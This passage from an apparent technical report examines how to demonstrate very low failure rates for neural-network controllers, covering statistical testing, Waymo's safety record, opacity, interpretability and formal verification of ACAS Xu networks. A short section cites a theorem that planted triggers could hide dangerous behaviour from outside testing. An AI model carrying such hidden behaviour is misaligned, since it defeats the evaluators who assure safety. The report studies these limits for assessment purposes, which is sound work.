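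The procedure takes a sample of images that the network classifies correctly and distorts each one many times at random to imitate glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise. For each distorted copy, it records the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to each image's scores and calculates the probability that the wrong answer would outscore the correct one. Then it averages these probabilities over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average can be from the true one.

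In its usual form, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / 2δ²

samples to bring the error down to δ. For 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, half a billion times as many as the zero-failure formula requires. At a million images a second, 4.6 × 10⁹ tests take 77 minutes and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ take 73,000 years. The difference arises because the usual form of the inequality has to work for any average, including one near a half, so it makes no use of the fact that the failures are rare. Sharper inequalities exist, and would bring the number back to a few billion if the measured average were close enough to zero.

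Levy and Perl don't deal with this gap. They count it as an advantage that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they never state the size. They do call the inequality "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers may have to abandon models that are safe enough. Every developer would have to abandon such models, because the test would need 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

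The fitted normal distribution estimates rare events from common ones, but a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples can't confirm that the scores still follow the curve that far out. To support the method, Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks, where the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true probabilities. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate for it. The method may well be useful for targets around one in a thousand.

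### Repairs, extra versions and other evidence

A program's failure rate falls as developers repair the faults they find, but reaching a very low rate this way can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first repair and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour target after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults would by then cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

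Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If versions fail independently, two that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could confirm that the versions fail independently. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than calculated, a century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs in the 1980s, joint failures were much more common than independent failures would produce.

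Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether assessors could show that software meets such targets by combining all their evidence: test results, the trend of repairs, redundancy in the design, and a record of good engineering practice. They found that each kind of evidence reaches a limit as the target gets stricter. Combining them supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but the result still fell short of what some real applications required, often by several orders of magnitude.

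People have since cited the paper as setting a fixed limit, usually a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Its authors deny this, and wrote in 2011 that the limit depends on the system and changes with technology and experience. They also regretted how little anyone had done to measure whether good practice works. For example, nobody had recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

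Judging by the accident record, aircraft software meets its targets. The argument that it does relies on engineers understanding the design well enough to be confident that it contains no faults, since software without faults doesn't fail. Littlewood and Strigini would now give this argument more weight. They think good practice is evidence that a system may be perfect, but not that an imperfect system fails less often than some particular rate.

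### How prior confidence shortens the test

After n hours without a failure, someone who knows nothing else about a system can expect only about even odds of another n. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor whose knowledge of the design makes them 95 per cent confident that it has no faults can expect another 10n hours, so a given period of operation needs only a tenth of the testing. This result comes from conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the few beliefs that the assessor can justify and calculates the worst case consistent with them. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate.

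The test adds little confidence here. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a system has no faults must already be at least 95 per cent sure that no fault will ever make it fail. After n hours of testing without a failure, the worst-case chance that the system survives another 10n hours rises only to about 96 per cent. Nearly all the confidence comes from the study of the design, so the argument depends on how sound that study is.

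*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars and compares it with a well-known calculation by the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe, a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is RAND's figure, and it follows from the zero-failure formula.

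Zhao and colleagues suppose that the makers were aiming for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and that an assessor has some confidence θ, before any road testing, that they succeeded. If ε is the death rate the makers aimed for, p the rate to be demonstrated and c the confidence required, the number of miles without a death is approximately

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / (1 − c)θ ] / (p − ε)

With θ at 90 per cent, this method requires 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ at 10 per cent it requires 476 million, so an assessor with weak prior confidence needs more testing than under RAND's method. The advantage of strong prior confidence also disappears once deaths occur. After 43 deaths, showing a death rate of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 6.4 billion miles with an ordinary Bayesian calculation and 79 billion with the conservative one, even with θ at 90 per cent. No amount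 of driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has given no grounds for believing it is lower.

Bootstrapping reduces the initial testing further. An aircraft type needs about 10⁹ safe hours over its whole life, but in the first year only a few aircraft fly, for perhaps 10⁵ hours in total. With the tenfold multiplier, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to justify that first year. That year's experience then justifies a larger fleet in the second, and so on. If exposure grew tenfold at each stage, the fifth stage would reach 10⁹ hours.

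Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that bootstrapping puts early users at greater risk. By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, he rejects it when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence in the design from the start. Their own defence, that the initial risk is already tolerable, depends on the same confidence. Without it, a company would be finding out whether its cars were safe by putting its first passengers and everyone near them at risk.

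### Whether an opaque controller can earn that confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby think that, at least for now, assessors can't be confident that a neural network is free of faults. That confidence comes from knowing how a design works and why it meets its requirements, but developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experimenting on a finite set of examples. The problem is worse for learned perception, where faults are known to exist. Any network that recognises pedestrians gets some images wrong, so its probability of perfection is zero, and an assessor can only hope that its errors are rare and harmless.

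Prior confidence could also come from the record of past systems, which an assessor can use without seeing inside a network. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, built and checked in the same way, proved safe over long service. If a hundred networks from one development process had each run for decades without a serious failure, there would be some reason to trust the next one. But no such record exists, and the only way to build one is to put networks into service before that confidence is justified. Long operation where higher failure rates are acceptable could supply part of the record, but evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is only weak evidence for 10⁻⁹, especially as a network may contain rare behaviour that no feasible test would trigger.

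Zhao and colleagues illustrate their assumption of 90 per cent prior confidence with a car whose learned systems are backed up by simpler safety channels, which use no machine learning and which engineers can verify by conventional means. The prior confidence is then confidence in those safety channels. The figure of 69 million miles is therefore no evidence that an opaque controller needs less testing, and it does not obviously apply to a car that depends on learned perception throughout.

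### What the robotaxi record supports

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has by far the most relevant data in this report's field of fast, opaque controllers.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they were involved in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is a reduction of 841 crashes, which implies about 185 against a human benchmark of about 1,025. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, Waymo gives a reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, which implies about three against a benchmark of 58.

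Luck can't explain differences this large. Even with only three serious crashes, the data are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13 per cent of the benchmark. The benchmark is a likelier source of error, since Waymo chose it and did the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* offers some outside support, reporting that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The institute used a different measure, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but both results point to a large improvement. For injuries, there is a strong case that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the kinds of street where the cars have mostly driven.

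The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the human rate of 2013, 270 million miles of driving would involve about three deaths. Even with no deaths over that distance, we could be only 94.7 per cent confident that Waymo's cars are at least as safe as human drivers, slightly short of RAND's standard. With a single death, meeting the standard would take about 435 million miles. The human rate also covers every kind of road in the country, so it is only a rough comparison for city driving.

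Showing that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. Showing that they are a hundred times safer, the factor that Herbert Diess's remark suggested, would take 27.5 billion. Waymo (2026) had counted just over 220 million miles by the end of March and was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach the first total in about 12 years and the second in more than a century, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

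The fall in serious injuries is still some evidence about deaths, because many fatal crashes are serious crashes that turned out worse. A car with 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes probably kills fewer people too. But this inference depends on deaths staying roughly in proportion to injuries. A rare fault that sent cars into motorway traffic at full speed could raise deaths relative to injuries without first causing more minor injuries.

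Waymo's headline figures combine deaths and serious injuries, and grouping failures can mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would not distinguish the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad prove that calculations on such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

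### When the conditions change

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them but continued to serve surface streets (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

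This hazard did not show up in the crash record beforehand. The human benchmarks on Waymo's safety page are for surface streets, so the comparison had little bearing on freeways. Total mileage is also a poor measure of experience with a rare situation, because a car may drive thousands of freeway miles for each closure it meets. The number of closures it has handled correctly is the relevant measure for this hazard. *Fortune* reported that month that, according to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in crash statistics.

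Three cars entering one closure also don't look like three independent failures. They ran the same software and met the same cones and signs, so a misjudgement by one was likely to recur in the next. The sample-size formulas all assume that failures are independent.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new driving a change of conditions might require. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver given strong prior confidence. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles there. At 80 per cent confidence it needs 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first city. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software. Waymo's cars drove their 270 million miles over several years, during which the software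 changed.

A regulator noticed the problem and withdrew the cars from freeways before anyone was hurt, as defenders of gradual deployment can reasonably point out. Bootstrapping depends on this kind of response. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves safety over the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. But Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, and the DMV found that the pattern persisted. Engineers have to infer from further testing that a repair to a learned component worked, whereas in ordinary software they can usually trace a fault to particular lines and show that a change removes it.

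That testing is now harder. Waymo must show the DMV that its correction works before the restriction can be lifted. But Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) quotes the order as covering "operating or testing" driverless cars on every freeway in California. The evidence will have to come from simulation, closed tracks, freeways in other states or cars with a person at the wheel, and each of these differs in some way from the conditions in which the cars failed.

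## Opacity and what it hides from an assessor

An assessor who cannot test a controller for thousands of years needs to know something about its design. The maker may keep the design secret, or the design may be too complex for anyone to follow. Sometimes nobody has said exactly what the controller should do, so the assessor has nothing to compare it with. People call all three "opaque", but each has a different remedy.

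### Secrecy, complexity and missing specifications

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but judges from its documentation that people could follow it if the owner published it. Such secrecy is a serious problem for a defendant but a smaller one for safety, because a regulator can refuse approval until the maker hands over the design.

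The network that shapes the plasma in DIII-D is opaque even to its makers, who can print all 38,000 of its numbers, so disclosing its design would not help. This second kind of opacity depends partly on who is looking. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person cannot survey every step of its justification. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adopts this definition. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a list of causes that includes technical illiteracy, secrecy and complexity. A regulator can overcome technical illiteracy by hiring a programmer, but no expert can read a large network the way a programmer reads code.

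A missing specification, as with Goodloe's hummingbird, comes from the task itself. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian" and that people also need examples. A hand-written pedestrian detector would therefore also lack a complete specification.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much each problem limits an assessor. They reviewed the methods that ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, recommends for verification (checking the design against its requirements) and testing. They counted highly recommended methods double. The table gives the share of methods that would remain usable, averaged over the standard's four levels of risk.

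| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Readable design, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable design | 26% | 97% |

These figures count methods rather than measure how much evidence of safety is lost, and they depend on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgment of which methods would still apply. The pattern is still plausible. A tester who knows the right answers can test an unreadable network almost as well as any other software. But testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest failure-rate limits, and an unreadable design removes much of the other evidence an assessor would need. ACAS Xu has this problem when engineers implement it as a network. Learned pedestrian detection has a worse one, because it lacks a full specification as well as a readable design, a combination the table leaves out.

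### What a readable design says about untested cases

Suppose a car's software calculates stopping distance as v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b is its braking deceleration. An engineer who reads that line knows what the software will do at 83.7 kilometres an hour, even if nobody has tested it at that speed. Correct test results at 80 and 90 would not be enough to establish this, because the program might contain a special case for 83.7, but the engineer can rule that out by reading the code. If a neural network gives the right distance at 80 and 90, it very probably gives something close to the right distance in between, but its weights contain no line that the engineer could read to confirm this.

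More training data doesn't close this gap. A specification covers every possible case, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set lists only some of them. Salay and Czarnecki point out that dangerous cases are often rare. Developers also can't count training as a check on the network, because training fits the network to those same examples.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* describes the common view that people can verify a transparent system in ways that black-box testing does not allow. It adds that a system of 200 logical rules may be easier to inspect than a statistical model with 200 parts, but that it is unclear whether this still holds with 100,000 rules or parts. Replacing a neural network with written rules therefore helps only if people can still follow the rules.

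People who approve a system don't necessarily need to understand every component. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises a principle from British nuclear regulation, that whoever approves a system must know enough about its risks to judge soundly and to answer for the outcome. An approver could meet this standard without knowing how a self-driving car's network detects pedestrians, if they knew how often it misses one and what the car does then. Bloomfield also warns of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. A readable design doesn't protect against this illusion unless someone has to explain how it works.

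### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for people to follow. Her argument has three main premises.

The first is that people need to find a model's mistakes. She cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which showed what kind of machine had taken it. Such a network can be accurate in one hospital and much less accurate in another, and its developers might never learn why.

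The second premise is that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute. Such an explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the original. It can't be perfectly faithful, because then it could replace the original. If it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps of the parts of a photograph that a network used, one as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other as evidence for a flute.

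Rudin's third and most disputed premise is that making a model interpretable usually reduces its accuracy little or not at all. A three-rule model based only on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in one Florida county about as well as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the models helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm had.

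This evidence is good for the cases it covers, which mostly involve tables of meaningful quantities such as age and number of arrests. COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed it without standard machine learning. She accepts that deep learning has "major performance gains" in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those networks without losing accuracy.

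The rule she considers is also milder than a ban on black boxes. It would prohibit deploying one for certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how well interpretable methods did on the same task.

### The argument for relying on results

Several writers on medical AI reject the demand for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Trials had shown that the drugs worked. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, if a black box diagnoses a disease more accurately than a readable model, insisting on the readable one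 leaves more patients undiagnosed.

The general version of this argument is reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán (2025) applies this view to algorithms in *Beyond transparency*. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and it is reliable if it produces true outputs "most of the time".

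Durán argues that measured accuracy is not enough, and that reliability must also come from sound development, a connection to established knowledge, and scrutiny by other experts. He discusses a network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. He argues that its developers had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal from their face, because nothing known about crime supports such an inference. In earlier work, he and Formanek listed verification and a history of successful or failed uses among the sources of trust.

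Durán adds that transparency would not have helped with the photographs, because showing how the network reached an output doesn't justify the output. That seems too strong, since a reader who saw that the network relied on the curve of a person's mouth would have had good reason to reject it, much as the word "portable" was a reason to distrust the X-ray network.

### Applying both arguments to fast control

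Nobody can read an explanation in the 250 microseconds between commands to the plasma, so explanations can help only engineers designing a controller, regulators deciding whether to approve it, and investigators examining it after it fails.

Rudin also objects to black boxes because a judge can't easily combine an unexplained risk score with facts the program wasn't given, and because clerks make typing errors when they enter more than 130 factors. Neither objection applies to a fast controller, which has no judge or clerk. Her doubts about explanations after the fact matter more, because an investigator usually has a single accident to explain. An explanation method that is right in 90 per cent of cases may well be wrong about that one, especially since accidents tend to happen in unusual conditions.

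Whether Rudin's rule permits a black box depends on the controller. ACAS Xu takes in a few meaningful quantities, such as distance and speed, and a network's only advantage there is that it saves memory. If the conventional version fits on the aircraft's computer and performs as well, the rule would exclude the network. For a car that has to recognise people from camera images, there may be no interpretable model of equal accuracy, in which case the rule would permit the black box.

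Reliabilism's standard of being right "most of the time" is reasonable for a scientific result that other people will check, but a plasma controller needs a stated failure rate. A controller that was right 99.99 per cent of the time would make a wrong decision every 2.5 seconds, although many of those errors would be harmless. Demonstrating reliability therefore means demonstrating the stated rate. Results alone could do this for rates around 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, but not for 10⁻⁹.

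The comparison with medicine also only partly fits control. A drug can be worth prescribing if it helps most patients, and a trial with a few thousand people can show that it does. Medicine relies heavily on trials because doctors often don't know what causes a disease. Structural engineers know why bridges stand, so they can justify a design by explaining why it will stand. Braking a car or steering an aircraft is closer to building a bridge in this respect, while predicting what a pedestrian will do is closer to medicine.

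*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that a user can rely on reliabilism to choose between the machine's judgement and the expert's only if one has been shown to be more reliable. Such cases are rare and hard to establish. In fast control, no user chooses between them in the moment, but whoever decides whether to install the controller needs the same evidence.

### A limit on what outside testing can reveal

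Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an assessor can be when they see only a system's outputs. The calculation compares two systems that behave identically except under a condition that is rare in testing, where one remains safe and the other does not. The assessor draws m test cases at random and uses the results to estimate the expected harm in deployment.

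Let ε be the probability that a test case meets the condition, δ the probability that a case in service does, and L the extra harm the condition brings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the assessor uses, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that none of the m test cases meets the condition. When that happens, both systems give the same results, but their true risks differ by δL, so no single estimate can be close to both.

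Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that has rarely been in snow. Suppose one test drive in a thousand has snow (ε = 0.001), the buyer drives only in snow (δ = 1), and the unsafe version of the car leaves its lane on every snowy drive (L = 1). After 100 test drives, the bound is 0.23, so the assessor's estimate of how often the car will leave its lane is off by at least 23 percentage points on average for at least one of the two versions. The bound falls to 0.09 after 1,000 drives and to 0.0025 after 4,606, the number that gives a 99 per cent chance of at least one drive in snow.

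The bound assumes that testers choose their drives at random. Real testers know about snow and can take the car to Norway in January. A single snowy drive would then settle the matter, because the theorem also assumes that the two versions behave completely differently in snow. So the result matters mainly for conditions that nobody has thought to test. Srivastava has a separate bound for testers who choose each case in the light of earlier results, when the dangerous cases follow no pattern they could exploit:

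(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

For 100 drives with the same ε and L, this is about 0.0002, a thousand times smaller, because dangerous cases in this setting are, on average, as rare in service as in testing.

Another theorem, on deliberate tampering, shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone with secret information could trigger dangerous behaviour that no practical amount of outside testing would reveal. All these results describe worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such hidden conditions. The results also assume that the safe and unsafe systems behave identically outside those conditions, but a car that handles snow badly would probably show some weakness in sleet or heavy rain, which would warn testers.

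None of the bounds applies to an assessor who can look inside the system. Srivastava considers a probe, a test that reads a network's internal activity and reports whether the dangerous condition is present. Its quality γ is the fraction of dangerous cases it catches plus the fraction of harmless cases it correctly passes, minus one. A probe that guesses at random scores zero. With any better probe, the number of samples that is enough to estimate the risk to within r, with a chance η of being wrong, is

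(18 / γ²r²) ln(12/η)

If the probe is right 95 per cent of the time in both kinds of case, γ is 0.9. Estimating the risk to within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence takes about 1.6 million samples from service and as many from testing. An advantage over outside testing is that the samples from service can be recordings, so engineers could collect camera footage from snowy roads without letting the car drive itself there.

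The formula is still too optimistic for this example. Its proof assumes that every test drive is evidence about how the car behaves in snow, when only one in a thousand is. It is also little help with the strictest targets, because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. An error of 10⁻⁹ would take more than 10²⁰ samples. An assessor would not need this kind of sampling if they fully understood the network's rule or had a mathematical proof of its behaviour, which engineers can sometimes obtain without understanding the network.

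### Interpretability as evidence of safety

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and assesses whether it makes systems safer. Researchers have worked out how small networks add whole numbers. By mid-2024 they could also extract features from models with billions of adjustable numbers. Features are patterns of activity that people can often recognise as concepts.

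Barez and colleagues nevertheless warn that people's understanding of how models work lags behind what the models can do, and that this gap may widen as models grow. They say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for crucial failures that other approaches handle badly. The problems they list include features that change when researchers repeat the extraction from a different random starting point, and false confidence from partial understanding. They also say it is an open problem whether the methods transfer beyond transformers, the type of network used in large language models. The DIII-D controller is a much smaller and simpler network, which should make it easier to study, but methods developed for language models may not suit it.

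None of the results described here gives a failure rate for a controller. Engineers would first have to know how often a probe misses a fault before they could use it to calculate one. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that the probe misses fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 46,000 known examples of the fault, and the probe would have to catch every one. This test can't be done for a fault that nobody has imagined, because there are no known examples of it.

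Interpretability is more useful for finding reasons to reject a controller than to approve one. If engineers discover that a car detects pedestrians partly by the pavement they usually stand on, they have found a hazard and can act on it without knowing the failure rate. Finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence, because the fault may lie in a part of the network they could not interpret. A clean inspection could still raise an assessor's prior confidence and so shorten the testing, but estimating how much would require the kind of service record that networks still lack.

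## Formal verification of neural network controllers

Engineers can prove that a neural network never gives certain outputs, even if they don't understand why it gives the outputs it does. A trained network with fixed weights is a long but simple calculation, and a program can work out what that calculation does to a range of inputs at once. This kind of proof, called formal verification, covers every input in the range, including those nobody thought to test, while a single test covers only one.

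### A proof for a network with two units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive. Otherwise it outputs zero. Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane, with negative x meaning left, and a network computes how hard to steer back:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

effort = a + b

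*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a network with this structure as its worked example. Engineers might want to prove that the effort never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

Bound propagation is the quickest method to try. It feeds the network ranges instead of single numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, then a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because a and b can't both be 1. When a is 1, x is 1 and b is 0.

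Case splitting removes the slack. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so the effort is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so the effort is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so together they prove the limit for infinitely many values of x. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

A program can also get this result without splitting, by bounding each value with straight lines instead of a fixed range. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that a + b is at most 1. The best current verifiers combine these methods, splitting only where the lines are too loose.

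Splitting takes much more computation as networks grow because each ReLU can be on or off, so n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. In the small network, however, one split determined the state of both units, and this happens often enough in larger networks to make many proofs feasible.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The system's original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. The networks together need less than three megabytes.

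Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and it scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. It starts from numbers that may violate some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one by one, splitting a unit into cases only after five repairs of that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units let the program settle all the others. These are some of their results:

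| Property | Result | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| The advice is "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
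| The advice is never a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 network | – |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

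Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof turns a famous hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

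y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

Here y is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the network can reach that total would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. This result applies to the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier to verify.

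### What verifiers can handle now

Verification researchers hold a yearly competition on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The original runs had taken up to several days, and some never finished. The network that shapes the plasma in DIII-D has about three times as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network, so its size alone shouldn't prevent verification.

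The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, within time limits that averaged 20 minutes per property. Each property concerns small changes to the pixels of one photograph, while some ACAS Xu properties cover a large share of all possible encounters, so the result doesn't show that a large image network is easier to assure than ACAS Xu.

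The tools can also fail on much smaller image networks. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 questions in a set that the organisers chose partly for their difficulty. One of the networks in that set classifies about 84 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, but its developers could prove that the answer stays the same under tiny pixel changes for only 66 per cent. Developers had trained these networks specifically to make such proofs possible.

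Verifiers have faults of their own. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main part of the competition. The winning tool gave one such answer, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Many tools also analyse the network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the computer that runs it rounds numbers, so a result very close to a limit may not hold on that computer. The competition already requires tools to supply the counterexamples they find, and its organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

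### From one decision to a whole flight

Engineers need to verify the closed loop, meaning the network together with the aircraft it steers, because a proof about one decision doesn't show that two aircraft will miss each other. Even if a network always advises a turn when an intruder is directly ahead, the turn may come too late, or the advice may change a second later.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to do this for the same prototype networks. They generously assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near collision, which they defined as two aircraft at the same height within 500 feet of each other.

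They divided these near collisions into 1.27 million groups. For each group they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and ran the networks to see whether they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until they found no earlier positions that could have led to the near collision, or reached a starting position more than 60,000 feet away. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

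The search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also produced near collisions from the same starting points. In one near collision, the aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal height contained about 17 near collisions, and a batch with changing height usually contained none.

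Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. Their results apply to an early prototype and reveal little about the lookup table it was meant to replace. But they show that proving sensible properties of a network, as Katz and colleagues had done, does not rule out fatal behaviour when the network is controlling an aircraft.

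### Reachability analysis and barrier certificates

Most closed-loop methods use reachability analysis, which works forwards in time. The program starts with a set of possible states, such as every position and speed a car might have. It bounds the network's outputs for that set, uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for the period analysed.

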